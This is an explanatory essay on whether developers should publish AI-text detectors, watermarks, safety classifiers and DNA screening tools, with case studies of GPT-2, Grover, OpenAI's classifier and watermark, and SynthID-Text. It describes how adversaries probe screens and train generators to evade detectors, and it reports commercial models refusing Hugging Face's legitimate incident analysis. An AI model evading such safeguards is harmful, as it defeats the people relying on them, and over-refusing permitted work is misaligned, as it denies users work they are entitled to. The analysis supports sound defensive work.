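# Whether and when to publish the detectors and safety classifiers that screen generative AI models

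## What a screen is, and what releasing one can mean

Generative AI models produce text, images, speech, computer code and designs for biological molecules. Developers, governments and other companies have built tools that assess what goes into a model, what comes out of it, or orders people place based on that output. *Screen* here means any such tool. Screens come in three main kinds.

A *detector* estimates whether AI, or one particular model, made a piece of content. A teacher who pastes a student's essay into a website to get a percentage is using one. Some detectors rely on statistical regularities of machine-made content in general, while others look for a *watermark*, a hidden mark that a model leaves in its output for a matching detector to find. A *safety classifier* labels a prompt or an answer as harmful, so that a company can block it or send it to a reviewer. If someone asks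 a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, for example, a second and usually smaller model reads the request, and the user gets a refusal. *DNA order screening* is a check done by companies that make DNA to order. When a university laboratory sends in a gene sequence, the company compares it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins before making it. This check is relevant to AI because models can now propose biological sequences, which are only text until someone makes the molecule.

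How much publication matters depends on who has to run the screen. Most people who need a detector's results, such as teachers, editors and election officials, work outside the company that built the model. A company that keeps its detector private can still measure how much of its own output it collects from the web, but the detector loses most of its usefulness. A blocking classifier runs on the company's servers, between the user and the model, and stops a request equally well whether or not outsiders have examined it. But if a developer releases a model with open weights (trained parameters that anyone can download and run), each operator has to supply the blocking. DNA order screening falls between the detector and the classifier. Customers never need to run the tool themselves, but all manufacturers need it because a buyer refused by one can try another.

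### Thresholds and false positives

Screens that learn from examples usually return a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which the screen flags an item. With a lower threshold, the screen misses fewer items but raises more false alarms. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless or human-made items that it wrongly flags.

In an invented example, a school checks 1,000 essays, of which a language model wrote 100. At one threshold the detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 human essays (2 per cent), so one in six flagged students is falsely suspected. At a stricter threshold it might catch only 60 and wrongly flag 3. If a model wrote only 10 of the 1,000, the same detector at the first threshold would produce 9 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones. The proportion of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where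 *p* is the share of items that should be flagged, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches and *f* is the false positive rate. For a chat service that handles millions of ordinary requests for every one from a would-be poisoner, *p* is tiny, and most flags are false alarms even when *f* is very small.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the screen. It can be an accusation of cheating, a delayed DNA order, or a refusal at a bad moment. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes one such refusal from July 2026. An autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the company's response team wanted AI help analysing more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. Commercial models refused requests that contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face attributed this to safeguards that treated the material as offensive hacking. The team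 finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

A screen's weights do not determine its threshold. Two schools can run the same detector at different thresholds and report quite different error rates, so a developer who publishes weights without recommending a threshold leaves an important part of the decision to whoever uses them.

### The parts of a release

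"Publishing a screen" can mean releasing several things, and a developer can release some without the others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, make the same point about AI research generally, where basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools each help different people. The table below gives a rough division for screens. In it, *probing* means submitting many items to a screen, or studying a copy of it, to learn what it misses.

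| Part | What defenders gain | What an adversary can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They can run the screen on their own machines, adapt it and test it without limit | Unlimited probing in private |
| Query access (users submit items and see the verdict) | They get verdicts, and can test at the pace the operator allows | Slower probing, which the operator can log, limit or cut off |
| Training data | They can find gaps and wrong labels, and train better screens | A picture of what the screen has and has not learned from |
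| Decision threshold | They can interpret a verdict and compare error rates | Knowledge of how much suspicion the screen tolerates |
| Method paper | They can criticise the design and build their own version | A general idea of the signals involved, useful mainly to experts |
| Test results | They can judge whether the screen is good enough for their purpose | An indication of the languages, subjects or formats where it is weak |
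| List of known failures | They can repair the screen and warn its users | A direct account of what gets through |

The gap between weights and query access is wider than the others. An operator who sees someone abusing query access can close the account, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Query access also comes in degrees. An operator can return an exact score or only a yes or no, and the score is more informative to honest and dishonest testers alike. A blocking classifier always gives some query access, because users learn something about where the limit lies from each refusal. Customers can therefore probe a company's classifier even if the company publishes nothing about it.

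Training data on a dangerous subject may be harmful to release, whatever it reveals about the screen. A good collection of examples for a weapons classifier, or a full list of hazardous sequences, may be an *information hazard*, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

Which part of a release helps someone most depends on their skill and money. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Code matters most to less capable actors, because experts can often reconstruct it from the paper. Trained weights matter most to those who cannot afford the training. This is true of honest and malicious users alike, so a release that lets a small newspaper use a screen also helps small-time fraudsters get it.

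A developer can also choose whether to release a screen before the model it concerns, together with it, or afterwards. An early release lets schools or platforms prepare, but outsiders can hardly test a detector for a model whose output they have never seen. Simultaneous release avoids a period in which the output circulates and nobody can recognise it. A later release creates such a period but lets the developer learn from real use. In a *staged release*, the developer makes a model or screen available in steps, with time between them to observe the effects.

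The audience can be the general public, registered users, vetted professionals such as fact-checkers, researchers under contract, other companies, a regulator, or no one outside the firm. Under *tiered access*, different people receive different parts depending on who they are and what they need. For example, a journalist might get query access, while an academic auditor gets the weights and the failure list. Wider access brings more use and scrutiny but also more probing. People who work on deepfakes call this tension the "detection dilemma".

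### The case against secrecy

The debate over secrecy is much older in computer security than in AI. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in his rules for military ciphers that a system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that its owners can change, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later said more bluntly that designers should assume the enemy knows the system.

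The case against "security by obscurity" is not a ban on secrets, though people often take it as one. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) concedes that hiding how a well-built system works may make an attacker's job harder. The paper objects to secrecy as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of safety and, in the security field's experience, tends to weaken designs over time as too few people examine them. That objection does not apply to secrecy as one layer among several, which is often what the developer of a private classifier has in mind.

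Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, try to model the experience mathematically. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine, and the first to find a flaw in a system "wins" it. Good hackers report the flaw for repair, and bad ones exploit or sell it. If several hackers examine the same system, each one's chance of winning is a weight that rises with skill, divided by the sum of all their weights. Open systems cost nothing to examine and closed systems cost something. The results also depend on the assumption that exploiting a flaw tends to pay better than reporting it, which has some support from interviews with hackers. A cost of entry therefore deters more of the good hackers than the bad ones. In equilibrium, bad hackers win a larger share of the value in closed systems than their share of the hacker population, and a smaller share in open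 systems. With enough hackers, and a further condition on how the two groups' rewards differ, a bad hacker is also more likely to be the first to find a flaw in each closed system than in each open one.

The result is about who finds a flaw first, and Park and Park leave what happens after discovery out of scope. They also note that the proof does not carry over directly if every hacker faces even a small cost to examine an open system. Their definition of "open" includes paying researchers for reports and promising not to sue them, so a company can encourage honest scrutiny of a screen in these ways without publishing any weights.

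The usual way to handle a newly found flaw is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports it privately, the maker repairs it, and a public description follows. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, describes this as a process for reducing an adversary's advantage during the repair, and warns that a public notice without a remedy can give the adversary that advantage. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* says that the finder proposes a timetable, the two sides negotiate, and they publish jointly on the agreed date. If they cannot agree, the finder may publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

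AI companies have adopted parts of the practice. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws or incidents, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know the reporting channels existed. Those who receive a report do not pass it on by default, so someone who finds a flaw affecting many companies' models has to notify each company separately.

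### Where learned classifiers do not fit

Kerckhoffs's principle depends on separating a design that everyone may know from a secret key that its owner can quickly replace. A learned classifier has no such key. Its behaviour is determined by millions or billions of parameters fitted to examples during training, so anyone who has the parameters has the whole classifier, including its mistakes. Watermarks come closest to fitting the principle, because a developer can publish the method and keep a key secret. But in schemes where the detector needs the same key that placed the mark, releasing a detector for people to run themselves also releases the key.

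Hall and colleagues generally favour openness but accept that AI differs from ordinary software. In ordinary software, the private data that passes through a system is separate from the system's design. Training data, however, shapes what an AI model does, so an outsider who lacks it cannot fully analyse the model. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. If people know the metric behind a consequential decision, they will change their behaviour to score well on it, and Hall and colleagues include the guardrails added to finished models among the places where such metrics are used. They know of no good analogue in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its details are public. Detectors fit that description rather well.

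Coordinated disclosure works less well for classifiers than for software because classifiers are harder to repair. A software patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through an automatic update. Shevlane and Dafoe give these as the reasons why publishing software flaws tends to favour defenders. A classifier's gaps are more like regions in a space of possible inputs that is too large to search. Its developer can add the reported examples to the training data and retrain it, which will probably fix those examples and some similar ones. Retraining will not show how many other gaps remain, and a broad enough correction may also make the classifier flag harmless items. People who downloaded an earlier version may never install the new one.

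An embargo that lasts until a screen's flaw is gone may never end. The finder and the developer can instead agree, for example, to wait until the worst known gaps have closed and then describe the rest only in outline. The Paraphrase Project, in which researchers repaired DNA screening before publishing its weakness, shows that delaying publication can still be worthwhile.

### Who gains from publication, and whom withholding delays

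If neither tradition settles the matter, someone has to weigh the gains to each side. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote a framework for doing this during the debate over OpenAI's text generator GPT-2. For attackers, they ask whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession, and whether he can understand and apply what he reads. They reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and say a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to adopt.

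Defenders gain little from a publication if they already knew its contents or lack the staff to use it. They also benefit only if publication brings more people to work on a solution, a solution exists, and it can be spread without too great a burden. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The imitation worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no one can patch that. A detector for synthetic speech might help in principle, but it could require surveillance of calls and a great deal of computing, and it would flag some ordinary conversations.

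The most important of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors for screens is *transferability*, or how easily defensive knowledge can be used for attack. An attacker who has a detector can tune a generator against it, and they give this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument rests on examples and comparisons between fields, without measurement, and leaves out every benefit of publication other than security. It also deals mostly with research that can itself be misused, whereas a detector, unlike a text generator, works as a defence as soon as it is published.

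Commey models counterfactual possession as a waiting time. His welfare model, which adds up the benefits and harms of a release policy for society, concerns open-weight models, not screens. If a developer withholds a model that is useful for both attack and defence, sophisticated adversaries get an adequate substitute after a random time, through theft, a rival's release or their own work. Defenders also get one after a random time. Each time follows an exponential distribution with its own rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. In the baseline, the average wait is about 1.05 years for adversaries and about 1.43 years for defenders.

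With a discount rate ρ, a group's expected discounted time in possession of the capability is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). This rises with λ, so withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Immediate release adds *q*e^(−λ*t*) to a group's expected capability at time *t*, where *q* is how useful the capability is to that group. If *q* is the same for defenders and sophisticated adversaries, their gains at one year are 0.50*q* and 0.39*q*, respectively, at the baseline rates. Opportunists gain nearly the full *q* because they would hardly ever have found a substitute.

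One of the four release policies that Commey compares gives the model to selected defenders before everyone else. The defenders benefit from this head start only if they have protection running before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and the window lasts for time τ, the probability of that is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). When defenders are slow, even a long window may not help much. At μ = 0.5 and λ = 4 per year, a one-year window gives them an 11 per cent chance, and extending it cannot raise that chance above one in nine.

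Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent, the early window for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures don't measure how often each policy would be right in practice, because Commey chose the input ranges for illustration. Controlled access came out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 per cent when he widened them.

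Applying the model to screens takes some care, because attackers and defenders both want an open-weight model for its capability, whereas an attacker wants to know what a screen misses. Without the published weights, an attacker could patiently query the screen or practice on a similar one that someone else has released. Commey gives no rates for either. The condition on the early window still applies qualitatively, since vetted users who receive a detector first gain a head start only if they use it before others learn its gaps by another route.

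## GPT-2 and Grover: text detectors published with their generators

In 2019 two research groups each released a text generator and a detector for its output. OpenAI published its detector at the end of nine months of caution about the generator. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI argued that a generator is the best detector of its own output, and that defenders would have little recourse if developers kept generators private. The two groups' largest models had the same size and architecture, and each group examined the other's work, so their reasons are easier to compare than most.

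### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text and could continue a prompt for a page or more. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation and spam, so it released only the smallest of four versions, with a paper and sampling code. It withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model.

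Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the other three versions followed. (OpenAI's earlier posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the smaller models.)

| Month in 2019 | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Outputs of all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
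| August | 774 million | First version of the report on social impacts, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, updated report |

The May dataset, OpenAI's *gpt-2-output-dataset*, mattered most for detection. It contains 250,000 documents from WebText, the collection of web pages GPT-2 was trained on, and two million machine-written texts. Each model produced 250,000 of these texts at each of two sampling settings, which control how freely the model chooses the next word. A quarter of the texts came from the largest model, whose weights stayed private for another six months, so anyone could train and test a detector for a model they could not run. However, they had only the samples OpenAI had chosen to generate, and could not produce, for example, a thousand school essays to test a detector on.

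OpenAI's simple detector was a standard statistical classifier fitted to counts of words and word pairs. Solaiman and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of human and machine texts, where guessing would be right half the time. Under one sampling setting, it was 88 per cent accurate for text from the smallest model and 74 per cent for text from the largest. Under the other, the figures were 97 and 93 per cent.

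Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the models under a form of tiered access. OpenAI's agreement limited each partner to approved research and barred it from passing the model on. Partners also had to submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. The agreements were laborious to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues suggest that a better system might vet researchers once and then give them access to several models. OpenAI used this arrangement for its generators but released its detectors to the public.

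### The November detector

OpenAI published the new detector with the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates this final release to 5 November.

OpenAI built the detector from RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words using the context on both sides. Unlike GPT-2, RoBERTa is not used to generate text. OpenAI fine-tuned (further trained) versions with about 125 million and 356 million parameters to distinguish the largest GPT-2's output from WebText documents. Accuracy was about 95 per cent. The transfer tests used 5,000 texts of each kind, each about 350 words long. Accuracy was lower on shorter texts and passed 90 per cent only at around 70 words.

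Accuracy depended heavily on the training examples. A detector that OpenAI trained on the largest model's text under a single sampling setting scored about 99 per cent on that setting and about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on another. A detector trained on samples with more varied settings scored between 94 and 97 per cent across all four model sizes and three sampling methods. Detectors trained on large models' text also worked better on small models' text than the other way round. One trained on the smallest GPT-2's text scored 99.2 per cent on that model's text and 85.0 per cent on the largest model's.

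OpenAI judged 95 per cent too low for the detector to work alone. In August it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy on a variety of generated text. The difference matters on a platform where people write most of the text. If a model wrote one post in a hundred and the detector erred equally often on human and model text, about 16 per cent of its flags would be correct at a 5 per cent error rate, and about 91 per cent at a 0.1 per cent error rate. The human-written half of OpenAI's test came from WebText, so the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on student essays or writing by people still learning English.

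OpenAI therefore wanted people to combine the detector with human judgement, public education and metadata, which is information about how a text arrived, such as how long someone took to write it or how many accounts share an internet address. Platforms already used such signals against spam, and the signals remain available however humanlike the text becomes. Solaiman and colleagues expected detection from content alone to fail eventually, because a perfect generator would reproduce the statistics of human writing.

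OpenAI admitted that publishing the detector "does let adversaries with access better evade detection". It published anyway, to help research on detecting synthetic text, and did not estimate how much the release would help attackers or researchers. Its decision was more defensible than this brief explanation suggests, because RoBERTa and the May dataset were public and a competent programmer could have built a similar detector. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, capable attackers and researchers both had counterfactual possession of the detector, so the release mostly helped people on either side who lacked the time or skill to train their own.

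### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a model that writes news articles from details such as a website, a date and a headline. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. Human raters gave articles from propaganda sites an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and gave Grover's rewrites of them 2.42.

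The detection experiment simulated a platform that has blocked a source of fake news and has plenty of real articles but only a limited number from that source. The team trained each detector on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 real ones from April 2019, then tested it on another 8,000. To turn Grover into a detector, they added a small classification layer and fine-tuned the result. They started from an earlier checkpoint of Grover than the one that wrote the articles, so that the generator and the detector would not share exactly the same parameters.

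The paper's headline result is 92 per cent accuracy for Grover against 73 per cent for the best existing alternative. Its detailed results put the best alternative slightly lower, at 70.1 per cent, and allow a fairer comparison by model size. The table below shows accuracy in recognising articles generated by the largest Grover model.

| Approximate size of detector | Grover | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
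| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 350 million | 79.5% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| 120 million | 71.3% | 67.7% | 67.2% |

BERT is an earlier model of the same type as RoBERTa. When Grover appeared, OpenAI had released only the two smaller versions of GPT-2, and the comparison includes no rival with 1.5 billion parameters. Among detectors of equal size, Grover led by about nine points in the middle row and less than four in the bottom row. More than half of the famous gap is therefore associated with detector size. The rest may partly reflect Grover's training on news, although the team also adapted BERT to news.

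Zellers and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the remaining advantage. Text drifts away from human language if a generator can choose any word, however improbable, so developers usually cut off the least likely choices at each step. Human writers occasionally use improbable words. If a generator keeps only the most likely words that together make up a share *p* of the probability, a human text of *n* words has roughly a *p*^*n* chance of staying within that limit throughout. With *p* at 0.9 and only 50 words, the chance is about half of one per cent. A long text without a single improbable word is therefore suspicious. Detecting this requires estimating which words the generator would have given a low probability, and a model of the same family does that best.

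Grover was even more accurate, at 98.8 per cent, when it had to distinguish a real article from a generated one with the same headline and other details. Zellers and colleagues suggest that it did worse on single articles because it had trouble calibrating its predictions. Moderators normally have no matching real article for comparison, so the lower figure, for single articles, is the relevant one.

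The team concluded from these results that keeping strong generators private would leave defenders badly equipped. Rowan Zellers made the wider case for release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). He thought the models of the time were too weak and too hard to control to do much damage, and that others could easily copy them, since the largest Grover cost about $35,000 to train. He also rejected query access as a compromise, arguing that an interface restrictive enough to prevent misuse would hamper research into defences, while a more permissive one would not stop malicious users.

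The team was more cautious in its release than in its argument. In June 2019 it published the code and the weights of the smaller models, and gave the largest to research teams that applied, and more than 30 did. Zellers disliked the vetting, which took time and followed rules that his group had made up alone. On 17 September the team opened the largest model to everyone, in a notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. By then several other large language models were public and anyone could try Grover in an online demonstration, so the team saw little harm in dropping the application requirement. It still asked researchers to apply for the news dataset.

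### When the generator is unknown

Grover's 92 per cent accuracy depends on training the detector on thousands of examples from the generator whose text it must detect. When Zellers and colleagues used only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover and no other machine text, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent. Filling the rest of the training set with articles from a smaller Grover raised it to around 78 per cent. Having a related generator therefore helps, but a moderator relying on a detector with that accuracy would still wrongly accuse many authors.

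Zellers expected a serious adversary to ignore the published weights and train a larger model. If he was right, releasing Grover did little harm, but the case for release is also weaker, because defenders would face a different generator. They would have few samples of its output and would have to hope that it resembled Grover closely enough for the published detector to work.

The evidence on that resemblance is mixed. Zellers reported in The Gradient that Grover recognised news articles by GPT-2 with 96 per cent accuracy without having trained on any. Solaiman and colleagues describe a test by one of OpenAI's partners, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute. The centre had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings to study how propagandists might use it, and then ran samples through Grover's public website. Grover identified only a small percentage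 of them as machine-written. It labelled nearly all the human texts correctly, but the sample was small.

The centre saw some value even in this poor result, because an investigator often wants to judge a network of accounts rather than a single post. If a detector catches 2 per cent of machine-written posts, it has a 98 per cent chance of flagging at least one post in a set of 200, assuming that its errors are independent. But a single flag is useful evidence only if the false positive rate is extremely low, and testing on a small sample cannot establish a rate that low. At one false alarm per thousand human posts, an innocent network of the same size would still have an 18 per cent chance of at least one flag, so several flags would be much better evidence than one.

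### How the two arguments held up

Within months, OpenAI's November results contradicted part of the Grover argument by showing that the best detector for a generator need not be the generator itself. RoBERTa detected GPT-2's output more accurately than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equivalent capacity did. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this to the greater freedom in designing a model that does not need to generate text. RoBERTa was new in the summer of 2019 and stronger than the BERT models in Grover's original comparison, so the two results may not conflict as directly as they seem.

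This affects what a developer has to publish. A detector made from Grover contains most of a generator, and someone could perhaps turn it back into one with further training. That risk is much lower with a detector made from RoBERTa. OpenAI could have released the RoBERTa detector while keeping the largest GPT-2 private, as it had done with the sample outputs in May. The Grover results support giving defenders plenty of output from a strong generator, which doesn't require giving everyone the weights. With the weights, though, researchers can generate whatever kind of text they need to test, which they can't do with a fixed dataset.

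Openness helped research in 2019, but most of the evidence concerns the generators and predates OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, released that November. Zellers and colleagues used the smaller GPT-2 models as rivals to Grover. Another group, whose work Solaiman and colleagues summarise, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake product reviews, and reached its highest detection accuracy, 97 per cent, with Grover on Amazon reviews. Neither project needed the RoBERTa detector, so these examples don't support OpenAI's claim that publishing it would advance research, though the claim may well be true.

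Withholding the largest model delayed access to similar models by less time than the nine-month schedule suggests. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, sooner than the average wait of about a year in Commey's illustrative baseline. One group of students published a similar model, while another student decided against publishing his after talking to other researchers. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its plan mainly to provide a complete test case of staged release. A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

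OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months. It saw people on public forums discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but did not see them write code for it. Its monitoring could not reveal what governments or organised criminals were doing. The findings suggest that ordinary abusers put little pressure on detectors in 2019, so the period provides almost no test of how much publishing a detector helps people evade it.

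Later evidence supports OpenAI's warning. *AuthorMist* (2025) found that people can train a text generator to evade existing detectors, including commercial services that do not publish their weights. The trained generator also evaded, to some extent, detectors that were not used in its training. Any detector that gives verdicts to the public is therefore vulnerable, and keeping its weights private only partly protects it.

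OpenAI's 2019 detector is a poor guide to detection now. The machine-written text it was trained on came only from GPT-2, and OpenAI's tests showed that detectors were less accurate on text from a larger model than the one they were trained on. OpenAI built a new classifier in 2023, and others have trained open detectors on more recent text. In the 2025 tests in *AuthorMist*, most detectors had an AUROC above 0.95 on unaltered machine text. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one.

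That score covers open and commercial detectors together and predates the models of 2026, so it does not establish how accurate a free detector is on current text. It also does not measure performance at a particular threshold. If the scores of human and machine texts follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only about 22 per cent of machine text at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. A school that downloads an open detector would need to test it on its own students' writing, and on text from the models they use, before choosing a threshold.

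## Text detectors after ChatGPT: withdrawn, withheld and open-sourced

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and teachers soon wanted a way to recognise its output. Over the next two years OpenAI published a text detector, withdrew it because it was often wrong, and built a text watermark that it did not release. Google put a watermark into its chatbot Gemini and open-sourced the code. The watermarks raised the harder question of what an adversary could learn from publication.

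### The AI Text Classifier

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released the AI Text Classifier, a web page where anyone could paste in text and get a verdict. OpenAI wanted feedback on whether such an imperfect tool was useful. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes the classifier as a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic, with the AI texts drawn from several developers' models.

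On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26 per cent of the AI-written texts and 9 per cent of the human-written ones "likely AI-written", although OpenAI had set the web tool's threshold to keep false alarms low. Suppose a school submits 1,000 essays, of which a model wrote 200. At those rates, the classifier flags 52 of the AI-written essays and misses 148. It also flags 72 of the 800 human-written essays. Only 42 per cent of the 124 flags are correct, so a teacher who acted on all of them would accuse more innocent students than guilty ones. For 90 per cent of flags to be correct, the classifier would have to catch the same share of AI-written essays while wrongly flagging only about 0.7 per cent of human-written ones.

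Results in a real school might have been better or worse than the challenge set suggests. OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and much worse in languages other than English, and told people not to base decisions mainly on it. A wrongly flagged student also has little evidence to contest the result with because, as Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* points out, an AI detector can't produce a copied source as a plagiarism checker can.

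OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy". This was possible because the classifier, unlike the GPT-2 detector, ran only on OpenAI's servers. The error rates were probably the most useful part of the 2023 release, since a school could use them to do the arithmetic above before relying on the tool.

### How a text watermark works

A classifier has to infer from the writing itself whether a model produced it, whereas a watermark is evidence that the developer deliberately adds by slightly changing how the model chooses words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, proposed a simple scheme that is now the usual introduction to the subject.

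A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The "green list" scheme changes the draw as follows.

1. The software combines a secret key, which is a long random number, with the token just written. The result starts a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share *g* of the tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
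3. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the process starts again with a new division of the vocabulary.

At δ = 2, the odds of choosing a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If the green tokens together had a 50 per cent probability before the adjustment, they now have 88 per cent. But if the model gave one red token a 99 per cent probability, it still chooses that token about 93 per cent of the time. The text therefore stays readable, and passages with little freedom of wording, such as formulas, carry hardly any watermark.

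The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. Someone writing without the key will hit the green list by chance, at a rate of *g*. If *T* is the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones, the test score is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text. With *g* = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens (about 150 words) has 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 128, z is 3.96. About 4 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A text of 50 tokens with the same proportion of green ones scores only 1.98, which about 1 in 40 unmarked texts would reach by chance.

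A developer can therefore calculate the false positive rate from the threshold on z, without collecting samples of human writing. In principle the rate is the same for a novelist and for someone still learning English, because neither knows the key. The calculation assumes that the positions are independent. A phrase repeated many times breaks that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts it only once.

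### The watermark that OpenAI withheld

On 4 August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a reliable way to detect essays written with ChatGPT but had not released it. According to the passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, people at OpenAI had debated the project for roughly two years, and the method had been ready for about a year. The Journal relied on internal documents and unnamed sources, one of whom said that release was "just a matter of pressing a button".

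The method was a watermark, so OpenAI was withholding the marking as well as the detector. Unmarked text accumulated with each month of delay, and a later release could not help anyone identify it, because a developer cannot mark essays that people have already copied and handed in.

OpenAI confirmed the method's existence the same day, in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the watermark highly accurate and resistant to local changes, but said bad actors could trivially get round it by altering the whole text. It also feared that the watermark would stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. It added that even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives across a large volume of text. It had put images and audio first because it thought they carried higher risks.

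Only the point about circumvention concerns security, and it is a weak reason for withholding the detector. The watermark was fragile whether or not OpenAI published a detector. It would seldom catch a determined deceiver, but it could still catch a student who pastes an answer unchanged. Brookings, a Washington research institute, had suggested in a guide to watermarking that a realistic aim was to identify most content from popular models, and that this would be of little use in high-stakes settings. A better security argument, which OpenAI did not make in its update, is that people might take the absence of a mark as proof of human authorship and trust a propagandist's text more.

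OpenAI worried that a watermark would correctly identify text from non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to polish their English, exposing them to teachers or employers who disapprove. How much this harms them depends more on the rules of the school or workplace than on the detector. A watermark test has no particular tendency to mistake non-native speakers' own writing for a machine's.

The commercial reason comes from the Journal's reporting, not OpenAI's update. In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one (the Journal, quoted in Willison, 2024). But the Journal also reported that nearly 30 per cent of the ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not. This objection would lose much of its force if every large provider had to mark its text.

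### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind described its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024 and released the code at the same time. Google provides a version for production use in Hugging Face's Transformers library and a reference version on GitHub for people who want to adapt it.

SynthID-Text replaces the green list with a tournament. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may be drawn more than once. The key and the last few tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for every candidate in each round. The software compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher value, choosing at random if they tie. It then compares the winners using new values, and repeats this until one is left, which becomes the next token. A detector with the key recalculates the values for a text and tests whether their average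 is higher than expected by chance.

In the smallest possible tournament, a model that gives "warm" a probability of 90 per cent and "cool" 10 per cent draws two candidates for a single round. If the key gives "warm" the higher value, "warm" wins unless both draws are "cool", so its probability rises to 99 per cent. If "cool" has the higher value, "warm" wins only when both draws are "warm", which happens 81 per cent of the time. If the values are equal, the probability of "warm" stays at 90 per cent. The average over all possible keys is also exactly 90 per cent, so researchers call such a watermark unbiased or distortion-free. A green list with δ = 2 that sorted the two words at random would lower the average to about 83 per cent.

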